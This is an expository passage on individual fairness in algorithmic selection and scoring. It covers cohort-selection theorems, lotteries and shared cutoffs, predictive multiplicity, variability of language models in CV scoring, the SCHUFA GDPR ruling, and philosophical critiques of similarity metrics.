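Let q_x(i) be the chance that x's placement is in cluster i, given that x is selected. Let S_x be the distribution of x's scores, also given selection. The theorem says that if selection is individually fair and, for some number α of at least 0.5 and every pair less than 1 apart,

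- δ is at most 2α·d(x, y) between any two placements in the same cluster, and
- the total variation distance between q_x and q_y is at most α·d(x, y),

then, under every permitted scoring rule,

MMD(S_x, S_y) ≤ 2α·d(x, y).

MMD is the mass-moving distance from the earlier comparison of job offers. The proof replaces every score in a cluster with the midpoint between the cluster's highest and lowest scores. No score moves by more than half the cluster's width, which is α·d(x, y). The two people's distributions over midpoints then differ only as much as their chances of landing in each cluster do, which is again at most α·d(x, y). The definition of MMD allots half of the distance to moving scores and half to the difference between the distributions, so doubling α·d(x, y) gives the bound.

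With α = 0.5, the process meets the metric's own limit, and larger values of α loosen that limit. A similar theorem covers unconditional scores. Two people's average scores can't differ by more than 1.5 times the mass-moving distance between their distributions, so a bound on that distance also limits the difference between their averages.

Under some technical assumptions, the clustering condition is necessary as well as sufficient for families whose rules must score placements in the same cluster almost alike but may score different clusters as far apart as 0 and 1. Suppose x and y are nearly identical, but x lands in one cluster 60% of the time and y lands there 40% of the time. A permitted rule could give 1 to everyone in that cluster and 0 to everyone else, so x would average 0.6 and y would average 0.4. In these families, a selection rule that keeps average scores fair must therefore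 also keep the whole distributions fair, up to a constant factor.

### Swapping one member

Dwork and colleagues work out two policies that a company might plausibly accept. Under the first, if y replaces x in a cohort, y's score must be within d(x, y) of the score x would have got. If Alice took Frank's place on his team, she would have to get his 57% chance of promotion, because they are equally qualified. The policy does not limit how far apart scores can be in cohorts that differ by more than this one swap.

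Each cluster here pairs a cohort that includes x but not y with the cohort in which y replaces x. A selection rule does well if it is monotonic, meaning that when y's overall chance of selection is at least as high as x's, replacing x with y never makes a cohort less likely to be selected. PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling are both monotonic, which is enough to keep unconditional scores fair up to a factor of two.

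Fair selection chances aren't enough once people have been hired. Suppose a company uses WeightedSampling to pick 11 people from 1,001, filling one place according to the classifier's chances, which add up to 1, and the other ten at random. The classifier gives a star a chance of 0.5, y 0.01 and x 0. Overall, y has about a 2% chance of being selected and x about 1%, which is fine if they are 0.01 apart. But x can only get a random place, and the star has the weighted place half the time, so x, once hired, works with the star about 50% of the time. When y is hired, it is often through the weighted place, which leaves the star out unless he is drawn at random, so y works with the star only about 26% of the time. If the metric puts the star at a distance of 1 from everyone else, the swap policy would allow a bonus for everybody on the star's team. Dwork and colleagues proved that for WeightedSampling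 no fixed multiple of the distance between two people is large enough to cover all such gaps.

Their replacement, the Conditioning Mechanism, gives each person x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people. Each person x then succeeds with probability w(x), independently of everyone else. If at least n people succeed, the mechanism picks n of them at random. If fewer do, it starts again.

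Repeating the tosses until exactly n people succeed can be very unfair. Suppose a company needs 10 people from a pool of 100, in which 9 have a weight of 1 and 91 have a weight of 0.9. The 9 always succeed, so only one of the other 91 can succeed if the total is to be 10. The 9 are certain of a place and each of the others has a chance of about 1%, although their weights differ by only 0.1. The Conditioning Mechanism instead draws 10 people from the roughly 91 who succeed, so the chances are about 11% for each of the 9 and 9.9% for each of the others.

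The proved guarantees are weaker than this example suggests. For cohorts of at least 12, the weights may differ by at most d(x, y)/1.6 and must add up to at least 1.5n. The mechanism then finishes within 1.6 rounds on average, and its selection chances are individually fair. But the theorem applies only with α = 12, so the bound on the mass-moving distance between two people's scores is 24 times the distance between them. Mass-moving distance can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about two people more than about 0.042 apart. The proof uses rough estimates, and the actual distances between scores are probably much smaller than the bound.

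The company also gives up some control over who gets a place. If the weights add up to exactly 1.5n and the cohort is large, about a third of the candidates whose coin flips succeed still don't get a place, so even a candidate with a weight of 1 has about a two-thirds chance.

### Scoring by quality profile

A selection rule designed for swaps picks people almost independently of each other, so it doesn't suit a company that needs a certain mix of people. The other workable policy allows more structure in the cohort but restricts the scoring more. The company sorts the population into quality groups, such as senior and junior, so that people in the same group are much closer to each other than to anyone outside it. A person's score may depend only on their group and on the cohort's quality profile, the number of members from each group. In two cohorts with the same profile, people from the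 same group get the same score, and scores for people from different groups differ by no more than the distance between the groups.

The company first draws a profile, for example 10 seniors and 5 juniors. It then fills each group's places with any selection method that is fair within that group. This would prevent the packing described earlier, because equally qualified minority and majority candidates have the same chances of joining a strong team or a weak one. Within a group, the company can still look for a balance of engineers and product managers.

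The distances within and between groups limit which profiles are allowed. Let β be the largest distance within a group divided by the smallest distance to another group, and suppose β is at most 0.5. Then the selection rates of two groups may differ by at most (1 − 2β) times the distance between them. For example, suppose a company has 40 seniors and 100 juniors, and the groups are 0.3 apart. If it selects 10 seniors and 5 juniors, the rates are 25% and 5%, a gap of 0.2. This is allowed if everyone within a group is identical, because β is then 0 and the limit is 0.3. If people within a group can be up to 0.075 apart, β is 0.25 and the limit falls to 0.15, so the company would have to select more juniors or fewer seniors.

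These conditions make unconditional scores fair. For scores conditional on selection, the proof also requires either that the company always use the same profile, or that the groups be completely different from each other and uniform inside. Using one profile is realistic for a firm that always hires the same kind of team. The scoring may be harder, since a manager couldn't reward the better of two seniors on the same team.

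### How useful a fair cohort can be

A fair selection method can still pick a poor cohort. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) looks for the fair method that gets the most value from a cohort. It assumes that a classifier has already given each candidate a fair score, and requires that any two candidates' chances of selection differ by no more than their scores do. Because the method relies on these scores, it doesn't need access to the metric.

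If a cohort's value is the sum of its members' scores, the best method is to shift every score by the same amount, then raise anything below 0 to 0 and lower anything above 1 to 1, with the shift chosen so that the results add up to the number of places. Each result is that candidate's chance of selection. A rounding procedure then picks the cohort by taking candidates two at a time and randomly shifting probability from one to the other. This keeps each person's overall chance the same and fills exactly the right number of places.

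For two places and candidates scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Chance for the candidate at 1 | Chance for each candidate at 0.5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 67% | 67% | 1.33 |
| WeightedSampling | 75% | 62.5% | 1.38 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 92% | 54% | 1.46 |
| Best fair method | 100% | 50% | 1.50 |

Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to be the more useful of their two methods. It does worse here because it fills one of the two places at random.

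Fairness doesn't lower the value of the selection in this example, since no pair of candidates is worth more than 1.5, but it usually does. With two places and candidates scoring 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, always taking the top two is worth 1.5, while the best fair method is worth 1.3175 and a plain lottery is worth 0.95. A stronger applicant can even make the company worse off. If the weakest candidate's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the value of the best fair method falls to 1.2975, because the improved candidate takes chances of selection away from the two strongest.

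Bairaktari and colleagues also consider a company that doesn't know what its candidates are worth. To protect itself in the worst case, the company can maximise the smallest ratio of a candidate's selection chance to their score. When the scores add up to more than the number of places, it does this by scaling all the scores down by the same factor and using the results as selection chances.

The impossibility result for candidates who arrive one at a time no longer applies if the company can keep some of them waiting. It can reject people immediately but accepts nobody until the end. For the worst-case goal, it can match the best fair method while holding only a fixed multiple of n candidates, where n is the number of places. For the sum of scores, the result is approximate. With an allowed fairness error of ε, the company holds at most about 2n + 1/ε people and loses at most n(ε + 2√ε)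 in value. For 10 places and an error of 0.01, that is about 120 people waiting and a loss of up to 2.1 out of a possible 10.

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) recommends selection chances of the same general shape when candidates are chosen based on reviews. In its Clipped Linear Lottery, a candidate's chance rises linearly with estimated quality, clipped at 0 and 1. The paper credits Bairaktari and colleagues with showing that this shape gives the best trade-off between individual fairness and quality. It also proves that a small change in one review can change the selection chances only by a limited amount, which matters when reviewers are inconsistent.

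None of this makes later scoring fair, because the optimisation controls each person's chance of selection but not who is selected with them. Suppose four candidates each have a chance of 0.5 for two places, and the rounding procedure picks one of the first two and then one of the last two. The second candidate never works with the first, but the third, if chosen, works with the first half the time. If the first is a strong competitor for promotion, the second and third face different competition even if they are identical. Shuffling the list before rounding would fix this case, but a company that wants a general guarantee still needs a scoring policy and a selection rule that is robust to that policy.

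### Limits of the approach

The robustness results use the same metric for selection and scoring. This suits a bonus for doing the job someone was hired to do, but it suits a promotion to management less well, because two equally good engineers may differ a lot as managers. Dwork and colleagues leave processes with more than one metric as an open problem.

The company must also know its policy before it selects anyone, and keep to it. It may change its pay scheme within that policy when the market changes, but not based on who is on the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have earned the largest one. Robust selection therefore reduces the supervision later managers need, but someone still has to check that they follow the policy.

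Employers and universities constantly use rankings with hard cutoffs. The framework excludes these rankings because they violate individual fairness before any later stage begins. Much current work on selection keeps the cutoff and tests group results instead of individual fairness. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) studies how to check whether the k highest-scoring candidates include acceptable numbers from each protected group. Its method treats candidates who tie at the cutoff and belong to the same protected groups as interchangeable, since swapping them leaves the group counts unchanged. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also measures fairness with group comparisons such as demographic parity (also called statistical parity), but doesn't optimise for them directly.

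## The outcome one person receives

A robust selection rule keeps similar candidates' chances close, but each candidate still ends up with one result. On one view of fairness, a person's complaint is about that result, and neither a fair chance nor good results for her group resolves it. An applicant who needs a loan to buy a house can't buy it if she is refused, even if she had a 59% chance of approval. This view is hard to apply because lenders can only estimate who will repay, so any method they use will refuse some people who would have repaid. Anyone who holds the view has to explain which of these refusals are unfair and which are only mistakes.

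### Separate draws and shared draws

A cutoff of 0.60 gives the applicants at 0.61 and 0.59 opposite decisions. A lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score is individually fair, but if the draws are independent, the two applicants still get opposite results 48% of the time. In nearly half of those cases, the applicant with the lower score gets the loan.

The lender could instead draw one random cutoff between 0 and 1 and apply it to everyone. The applicants' chances are still 61% and 59%, but they get opposite results only if the cutoff lands between their scores, which happens 2% of the time. The lender could also make opposite results more common without changing anyone's chances. If it draws one random number between 0 and 1, approves the applicant at 0.61 when the number is below 0.61, and approves the applicant at 0.59 when the number is above 0.41,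 they get opposite results 80% of the time.

| Method | Chances of approval | Both approved | Both refused | Opposite results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at 0.60 | 100% and 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Separate draws | 61% and 59% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| One shared random cutoff | 61% and 59% | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Opposed draws | 61% and 59% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last three methods equally satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which limits the gap between two people's chances but not how often their outcomes differ. With these chances, the lowest possible rate of opposite results is 2%, because that rate can't be smaller than the gap between the chances.

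*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) studies this problem for organisations that want a fixed rule. A lender might want one because a refused applicant could otherwise keep reapplying until a random decision went her way. The lender can draw a rule at random once and then keep it. An earlier method did this by giving each applicant, in effect, a personal random cutoff. Wu and colleagues proved that this method can be almost as unfair as possible. For a population of any size, there are cases where the original random decisions are individually fair but every pair of people gets opposite results about half the time.

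A shared cutoff preserves individual fairness completely, but it makes the number of approvals hard to predict. Suppose 200 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Either method approves 100 of them on average. With separate draws, the standard deviation is about 6 people. With a shared cutoff it is about 58, and the lender could approve nobody or everybody, which few banks could plan around. For metrics that allow a certain kind of hashing, Wu and colleagues offer a compromise in which similar people usually share a cutoff and dissimilar people usually don't. It would give the applicants at 0.61 and 0.59 opposite results at most about 3% of the time, and the number of approvals would be more predictable than with a single shared cutoff.

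If the shared cutoff happens to be 0.60, the applicant who scored 0.59 gets the same result as before, though the lender can now say that the cutoff might have been different.

### Equalising error rates by lottery

Lenders can also use lotteries to pass a group test. Small and colleagues examine a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced in 2016. It sets two cutoffs for each demographic group. The lender refuses everyone below the lower cutoff, approves everyone above the upper one, and gives everyone in between the same chance of approval. The lottery makes decisions less accurate for the groups whose scores predict repayment best, until their error rates match those of the group with the least predictive scores.

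One problem is the sudden jump at the lower cutoff, where an extra half point of credit score gives an applicant a 50% chance of a loan. Another is that a better score doesn't help at all between the cutoffs. A white applicant with a score of 25 has the same 50% chance as one with 49.5, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. Small and colleagues also object that some black applicants get a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can get at any score, while no black applicant can get a 50% chance. This seems less serious, since an applicant has little reason to care whether people in another group can get exactly the same odds as she does.

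Their remedy replaces the fixed chance with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower cutoff to 1 at the upper one. For any given pair of cutoffs, the average chance between them stays the same. They tried four shapes of curve on the TransUnion credit data, refitting the cutoffs each time. An applicant at 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one at 25. Accuracy for white applicants stayed at about 82.4%. The gap in error rates between groups stayed below 0.0002, compared with 0.28 when each group had its own most accurate single cutoff.

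The flattest curve for white applicants rises by at most 0.027 per point of credit score, so the half point between 24.5 and 25 now changes an applicant's chance by less than 1.4 percentage points. But the method guarantees only a finite slope, which can still be steep. One of the curves for black applicants rises by as much as 0.416 per point, so half a point could change an applicant's chance by about 21 percentage points. The method also protects similar people only within the same group, because Small and colleagues assume that two people of different races are too far apart to count as similar.

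They also tested the method on COMPAS scores, where the lottery decides whom to label high risk. With the fixed chance, any white man with a score between 24 and 41 had an 11.6% chance of the label, even though men at the top of that range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as men at the bottom. The curves fix this with little effect on accuracy. They still leave some defendants' labels to a random draw, which is much harder to defend than a lottery for loans, because a defendant could fairly say that the court should have judged her case.

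### Whether a chance satisfies a claim

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether giving someone a chance benefits her if she then loses. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond imagined a benefit that only one of two people can have. If only the total expected benefit matters, giving it to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the other person "a fair shake".

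The philosopher John Broome developed this into a theory of fairness in 1990. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, explain it with two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way. Both have a claim to the kidney, meaning that it is owed to them in fairness. Giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser what Broome called "surrogate satisfaction", a chance at the kidney in place of the kidney itself. Broome also argued that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, it is hard to justify giving no chance to someone whose claim is slightly weaker, so he favoured lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim. The applicant at 0.59 could make nearly the same argument against the cutoff.

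Sceptics can ask what the loser still has once the draw is over. In a story by the economist Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The loser argues that she should toss again, because she preferred tossing a coin to simply giving the other child the treat. She replies that he has had his chance. Most people would side with the mother, which suggests that fairness here depends partly on what happened before the draw. But her reply also implies that the loser now has neither the chance nor the treat.

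Which division seems fairer can depend on whether it is judged before or after the draw. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which two fishers divide up fishing grounds with uncertain catches. One division looks fair beforehand because each can expect 10 tons of the fish they prefer, but there is more than a 99% chance that at least one will envy the other once the catch is in. Under another division, one fisher envies the other from the start, but there is a 99% chance that neither will be envious after the catch.

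Other critics accept lotteries for equal claims but object to weighted ones. Brad Hooker compares a patient who would die without a medicine with one who would only lose a finger. In a weighted lottery the second patient would sometimes win, which Hooker thinks would be very unfair. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood doubt that anyone can measure how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues answer that every allocation method has to measure something, and that uncertainty about people's claims is a reason to randomise.

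They accept Hooker's point and propose a partial lottery. An organisation with 100 places would give 50 to the people with the strongest claims, then hold a weighted lottery for the other 50 among the next 100 people. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Picking the top quarter by predicted risk was right about only 63.3% of those selected, and the partial lottery lowered that by 0.8%. With predictions this rough, the order of people near the cutoff contains little information, so shuffling them reduces accuracy only slightly.

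Lotteries also help when several organisations judge the same people. If the applicant at 0.59 tries five lenders that use the same score and cutoff, all five refuse her. If each lender instead held its own lottery with a 59% chance of approval, the probability that all five refused her would be about 1%. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, partial lotteries that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%.

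But the argument depends on scarcity. A hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it has to refuse one of them, whereas a lender with enough capital could approve both applicants without a lottery. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on her own case and not against other defendants. This exclusion would rule out the random COMPAS labels.

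Scientific funders already use partial lotteries, often so that panels don't have to argue over proposals of nearly equal quality. Most sort proposals into three tiers: accept, lottery and reject. This moves the cutoff problem to the edges of the lottery tier. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* gives an example with two awards and eight proposals, in which one extra point from one reviewer raises a proposal's chance from zero to one in three. It also found, in real data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

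### When equally accurate models disagree

Some outcomes depend on chance even without a lottery. Suppose a lender trains two models, and each classifies 85% of borrowers correctly. If their errors don't overlap, the models disagree about as many as 30% of borrowers. When only one model would approve an applicant, her result depends on which model the lender chose, and the lender can't justify that choice by accuracy. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that described the result as a "crisis of justifiability".

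*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that a prediction is arbitrary in this sense if an equally valid model could have given a different one, whether or not the prediction was correct. An applicant who would have defaulted can therefore complain that her refusal was arbitrary if an equally valid model would have approved her. If every good model would have refused an applicant who would have repaid, the refusal was mistaken but not arbitrary.

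Models with similar accuracy may rarely disagree about individuals as much as they theoretically could. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built many models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models agreed about individual inmates much more often than the theoretical minimum. When the models disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo recommend using the lowest risk that any of them assigns.

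This resolves the doubt in the inmate's favour, because no equally good model in the set would have given them a better result. The policy can't flag more people than any single model in the set would, so it also can't catch more of those who reoffend. External audits had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many of them. The lowest-risk rule also doesn't work when places are limited, because giving everyone their best score doesn't create more places. Jain and colleagues suggest that, when places are limited, a model be retrained several times on random parts of the data. People whom every version selects get a place, and the rest get a chance that depends on how many versions selected them. In the Swiss data, one type of model assigned 32% of the places this way, and its success rate fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

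A language model can give different answers to the same input. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs against job descriptions seven times each, with the same instructions every time. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, generate text. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

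| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (out of 100) | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that changed | Top-five places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 5.6% | 29.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's scores varied by little more than a point, but on average nearly one of the five shortlisted candidates lost their place in each run. This was partly because the scores were coarse and often tied at the cutoff. An employer that runs the model only once won't know whether another run would have produced a different shortlist.

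A model that gives repeatable scores can still be unfair. Laya gave identical scores every time, but when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line about the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 11.8% and 23.5% of its top-five candidates dropped out. For GPT-6 Luna, such changes moved about as many candidates as running the model again. An audit based on one run could therefore mistake noise for bias or miss bias that the noise hides. The same caution applies to *HALF* (2025), which found that changing only demographic details reversed from 9.1% of résumé decisions (Claude 4) to 37% (a small LLaMA model).

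Repeatability also varies a lot between models. On a set of financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two small models gave identical answers every time at their least random setting, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time.

Wording can also affect the outcome. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Two older OpenAI models and JEV then chose a remedy for each version. The rates at which groups got money differed by at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed the facts, but decisions still varied among the rewrites that two independent checkers had passed.

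Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For one of the OpenAI models, this cut the gaps between education levels and between social classes by around 90%, but it didn't make individual decisions more stable. So a company could reduce the gaps between groups and still give a person a different answer because of how she phrased a sentence.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that organisations using a system under the EU's AI Act should be able to see when equally good models give a particular person different results. A bank could then review that person's file again. If every lender used the same stable model, the disagreement would disappear, but every lender would then reject the same people. This may already be happening to some extent in hiring, since *Correlated Errors in Large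 Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes and warned that employers could repeatedly screen out the same applicants.

### Complaints that need no comparison

A person can also object to a result that everyone else received. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system satisfies the Lipschitz condition because it treats everyone identically, but Fleisher thinks applicants who could have succeeded at college can rightly call it unfair. In his other example, the makers of a risk assessment system raise every defendant's reoffending risk score by the same amount for no reason.

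Group tests don't reliably catch these cases either. A system that rejects everyone has the same admission and error rates in every group. A calibration test would catch the inflated risk scores, because fewer people would reoffend than the scores predicted, but a system that outputs only yes or no has no scores to check.

Defenders of individual fairness can reply that these systems are wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust or simply harmful, but not unfair. This is the answer that Ben-David and colleagues' comparative definition of fairness would require. Fleisher responds that on John Rawls's influential theory, justice is fairness, and that many philosophers think fair treatment must be treatment one can justify to the person affected. He adds that if a rejected applicant called the system unfair, nobody would feel the need to correct her. (His other objections concern the similarity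 metric.)

The choice of word matters less than Fleisher's last point, that a definition which passes such a system is a poor guide to whether anyone should use the system. But his applicants still need some standard for what they were due. Capable applicants have a strong complaint if the college has 500 empty places, but hardly any if it has lost its funding and can't teach anyone. The loan applicant who says "I would have repaid" has the further difficulty that nobody will ever find out whether she is right, because the lender refused her.

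Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a way to separate bad outcomes from unfair procedures. They start from whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need, effort or guilt. An outcome is unjust if two equally deserving people end up with different benefits. A procedure is fair only if equally deserving people have the same expected benefit whichever socially salient group they belong to, meaning a group that affects how people treat each other in many parts of life, such as race or gender. If U is the benefit, j what someone deserves, and g and g′ any two such groups, the principle requires

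E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

One of their examples is an algorithm that grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs it gives are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 deserving Muslim students. If an A is worth 1 and a B is worth 0.5, a Buddhist student who deserves an A can expect 0.51 and a Muslim student almost 1. The algorithm is unfair because the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, even though its grades are equally reliable for both groups.

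The principle is much weaker than Broome's, which would require every student who deserves an A to have the same chance of getting one. Loi and colleagues allow individual chances to differ as long as the averages match across groups. If innocent people born on odd dates are convicted slightly more often, the extra convictions are unjust, but the procedure can still be fair because birth dates have no social significance. By the same reasoning, a lottery is fair even if it gives people things they don't deserve.

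An innocent person in prison may find this distinction unhelpful, but it lets us say that she was wronged without calling every fallible court unfair. The principle can't account for the unfairness of Fleisher's college, because equally deserving people from different groups all have the same chance of admission, which is zero. Loi and colleagues present the principle only as a necessary condition for fairness, so the example doesn't refute it.

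### When a score counts as the decision

To challenge an outcome, a person has to know who decided it. When a bank follows a score supplied by a credit bureau, each can claim that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

A lender refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights of the different factors secret. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

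The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

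Article 22 permits automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human review the decision, to give their view and to contest the result. The court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it. If a bank automatically refuses everyone below 0.60, the credit bureau that gave an applicant 0.59 has in effect already decided. If a loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, the bureau probably hasn't. The law lets the applicant contest an automated decision without finding anyone whom the bank treated better, so she can pursue a non-comparative complaint. But it doesn't entitle her to the loan, and a human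 reviewer may well apply the same cutoff.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result. It suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. The applicant at 0.59 might then learn that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment.

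## Who decides which people are similar

The applicant at 0.59 could reply that one late payment doesn't make her a different kind of borrower from the applicant at 0.61. To settle that under individual fairness, someone has to supply a similarity metric, and critics doubt that anyone can do so without already knowing what is fair.

### Moral judgements inside the metric

Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one from a wealthier family than the other. An admissions system trained on past decisions scores the wealthier applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7. If the designer treats family wealth as irrelevant, the distance between the applicants might be 0.01, and the 0.2 gap in their scores violates individual fairness. If the designer counts wealth as relevant, the distance could be 0.3, and the same scores would pass. Wealth may well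 help predict who graduates, but someone has to judge whether counting it would be unfair, because the data can't show that.

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness, because anyone who applies it must already have decided which differences are fair to consider. A university might count race because racism will hold some students back, or it might count race to correct for past injustice, and the concept of similarity doesn't distinguish the two. Dwork and colleagues had suggested that a system for comparing cardiology patients might supply a metric, but Fleisher doubts that a tool built for diagnosis would contain the necessary moral judgements. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, also find the definition circular, and describe individual fairness as a tool for implementing fairness once somebody has defined it.

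This objection is strong against individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but much weaker if individual fairness is used as a test. A rule of equal pay for comparable work also needs someone to decide which jobs are comparable, yet people can still use it to catch an employer who breaks it. Fleisher similarly allows that once people have made their moral judgements, they can collect them in a metric and use the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that conflict with those judgements.

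### Judges who share a bias

The obvious way to get those judgements is to ask people. Fleisher worries that people have biases they don't know about, and that a metric built from their answers would turn those biases into the standard of fairness.

Asking more people reduces only random errors. Suppose 100 judges estimate the distance between two applicants who should be 0.3 apart. Each estimate has a random error of about 0.2, and every judge also overstates the distance by 0.1 because the applicants are of different races. Averaging the estimates reduces the random error to about 0.02 but leaves the shared error of 0.1. A metric based on this average would put the applicants about 0.4 apart and allow a larger gap in treatment than it should.

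Moral philosophy has the same problem, since it also relies on people's intuitions about cases. Philosophers usually check these intuitions against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. Fleisher similarly recommends using group statistics alongside any learned metric, because the statistics can reveal a bias that shows up only across many decisions.

### Values without a common scale

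Fleisher's last objection is that some metrics can't exist. An admissions committee is torn between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grade average and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee is still torn.

If the two had been exactly equal, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening, and many take it as a sign that the values involved have no common measure. Fleisher turns it into a contradiction by adding Alice, an ideal student. Let C be Claire before the retake and C+ Claire after it. The committee can't choose between Bridget and either version of Claire, so both versions must be as far from Alice as Bridget is:

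d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C) and d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, C+).

But Claire's application has improved, so d(Alice, C+) < d(Alice, C). No three numbers can satisfy all of this.

The contradiction depends on treating "we can't decide" as "exactly equally far from Alice". The committee could instead set Bridget's distance from Alice at 0.300, Claire's at 0.310 and the improved Claire's at 0.305, and admit that the order of Bridget and Claire means nothing. Individual fairness only limits differences in treatment, so an arbitrary difference of 0.01 in distance would hardly affect anyone's chances.

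It is harder to set the distance between Bridget and Claire themselves. Nothing about charity work and science prizes shows whether it should be 0.05 or 0.6. At 0.05 the college must give them almost the same chance of admission, while at 0.6 it can give them very different chances. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, but acknowledges that this would constrain treatment less because the ranking leaves out the size of the differences.

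### Learning the metric from data

Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help decide which people are similar. Eva considers how this would work for a system that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. A second algorithm would find the characteristics that best predict liking the film, and two people would count as similar if they matched on those characteristics.

The second algorithm is also predictive, so its fairness is open to question too. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, which would have to come from a third algorithm, and so on. The designer could stop the regress by testing the second algorithm in some other way. Eva finds that artificial and asks why the Lipschitz condition, if it is a requirement of fairness, shouldn't apply to both algorithms. The remaining option is to trust the second algorithm without testing it.

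Dwork never presented individual fairness as the whole of fairness, so adding another test is less artificial than Eva suggests. The regress would defeat individual fairness if it had to be the only test. The Lipschitz condition also may not suit the second algorithm, which chooses characteristics and doesn't decide how anyone is treated. The regress argument works better against the hope of getting a metric without human judgement.

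Eva also objects that equally accurate models can produce different metrics. Suppose one model predicts repayment mainly from income and another, just as accurate, mainly from years in the same job. Two applicants earn the same, but one has been in her job for a year and the other for ten. The first model might put them 0.02 apart and the second 0.5, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either figure.

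Dwork and colleagues also suggested considering how people want others to compare them. Eva replies that many people would have no preference between the candidate metrics. A member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might also choose a metric that can't detect racial bias, and it would be odd if that choice made a biased system fair.

One could avoid choosing characteristics by counting two people as similar when they have the same true chance of the outcome. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, examines a version that requires equal treatment only when the chances are exactly equal. With detailed data, hardly any two people have exactly the same chance, so the requirement applies to almost nobody. A rule based on the size of the difference in chances would be stricter, but someone would have to estimate those chances, which brings back Eva's second algorithm.

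### Gerrymandering individual fairness

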